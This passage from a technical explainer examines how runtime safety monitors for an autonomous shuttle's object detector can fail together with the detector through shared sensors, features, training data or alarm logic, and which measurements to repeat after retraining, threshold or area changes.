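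A simpler monitor might do better, such as a laser scanner with a rule to brake if something solid is too close. Engineers could prove that the software follows the rule, but Littlewood and Rushby see little point in a perfect monitor if the property it checks is a poor sign of danger. On an American Airlines flight in 1997, a monitor followed its specification, which treated roll rates above 40 degrees per second as evidence of faulty data. The aircraft was stalling and really was rolling that fast, so the monitor triggered a reset that blanked the cockpit displays while the pilots were trying to recover.

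### Shared sensors, features and training data

A perception monitor often shares parts with the detector it checks. If both use the same camera, low sun can make both fail. If this accounts for 0.001 of the shuttle's 0.010 hazards an hour, even an otherwise perfect monitor could stop at most 90% of hazards. If a detector update then halves all the other hazards, low sun accounts for 0.001 of the remaining 0.0055, and the maximum falls to 82%.

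Many monitors also use the detector's features, the internal values it computes from an image. If those values contain no trace of a pedestrian, the monitor has little evidence that the detector missed one. This may be why RiskMonitor, with one of its planners, missed most collisions with undetected objects. Retraining the detector also changes what the values mean, so a monitor fitted to the old values may no longer work at all.

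Shared training data can cause the monitor and the perception model to fail together, even if the monitor is a separate network with its own camera. If neither network has seen a pedestrian in a heavy winter coat, both may treat her as background. Using different sensors and methods reduces these shared failures, but the monitor's share still depends on the model. In the CARLA experiment, the monitor's share fell even though it had its own sensor and used no training data.

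The alarm logic can also create a link. Littlewood and Rushby describe an Airbus A340 that lost power in two engines in 2005 because their tanks were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. An independent device measured the fuel levels, but the warning computer ignored its alarm unless both main fuel computers had failed. One of them could not send commands to the pumps but still counted as healthy, so the alarm was ignored. The rule was probably meant to prevent false alarms. The shuttle's team would create a similar link if it ignored alarms whenever the detector reported high confidence.

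Terrosi and colleagues ask whether training a controller on its monitor's alarms would reduce the share further. Some methods do something similar. *Neural Control and Certificate Repair via Runtime Monitoring* (2024) uses a monitor's warnings as additional training data to repair a controller. In *A Safety-Critical Decision Making and Control Framework Combining Machine Learning* (2022), a controller learns to avoid actions that activate a separate safety controller.

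Such training would tend to remove the hazards that the monitor already catches. In the extreme case, the shuttle's detector would no longer cause the 0.008 hazards an hour that the monitor used to stop, but would still cause the 0.002 an hour that the monitor misses. The share of hazards that the monitor stops would fall to zero, but the number of collisions would not change. To prevent more collisions, the team should also collect the hazards that the monitor misses and train the detector on those.

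### What to measure again after a change

The table lists the main measurements for three kinds of change.

| Change | Measure again | Can be reused |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained detector | hazard rate, timely detection share, false alarms per hour | recordings with true object positions, test scenarios, stopping distances |
| New threshold | timely detection share, false alarms per hour | hazard rate, saved monitor scores, simulation runs with the monitor off |
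| New operating area | hazard rate, mix of situations, false alarms per hour, harm per needless stop | shares measured in situations that are the same in both areas |

After retraining the detector, the team has to recheck the monitor's threshold, because the same score may no longer indicate the same likelihood of a detector error. The old recordings are still useful, but the team has to recompute their good and bad labels from the new detector's errors. If the monitor uses only the raw image, its scores on those recordings stay the same unless the team retrains the monitor too.

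A new threshold is the easiest change to test, because the team can apply it to the saved scores and see which recorded frames would raise an alarm. The team still has to repeat the closed-loop runs with the monitor on.

In a new area, the team can reweight the old shares to match the new mix of situations, provided the situations are alike in both areas. Night-time results from well-lit streets, for example, may not hold on a dark country road. The harm per needless stop also changes if traffic is faster or vehicles follow each other more closely.

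Guerin and colleagues define safety gain, residual hazard and availability cost for a particular model and monitor together, so all three need recalculating when the model changes. In the example where the update removes only hazards the monitor already stopped, safety gain falls from 0.008 to 0.003 prevented collisions an hour, while residual hazard stays at 0.002. Reporting both would show the team that the updated model avoids collisions the monitor used to prevent, but that passengers are no safer.

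A better detector also makes the monitor harder to test. If the new detector fails in half as many scenarios, the team needs to run about twice as many to measure equally precisely what share of failures the monitor catches. Testing only the scenarios in which the old detector failed would save time, but it would miss failures that only the new one has.

The old system's failure history can still count as evidence about its replacement. *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced* (Littlewood, Salako and colleagues, 2020) proposes a cautious statistical method for using it. For the shuttle, the relevant history covers the whole vehicle with its monitor and fallback running. To rely on that history, the team needs evidence that the whole vehicle is at least as safe after the update. Better results for the detector alone are not enough, because C5 was safer than C2 without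 the monitor but not with it.
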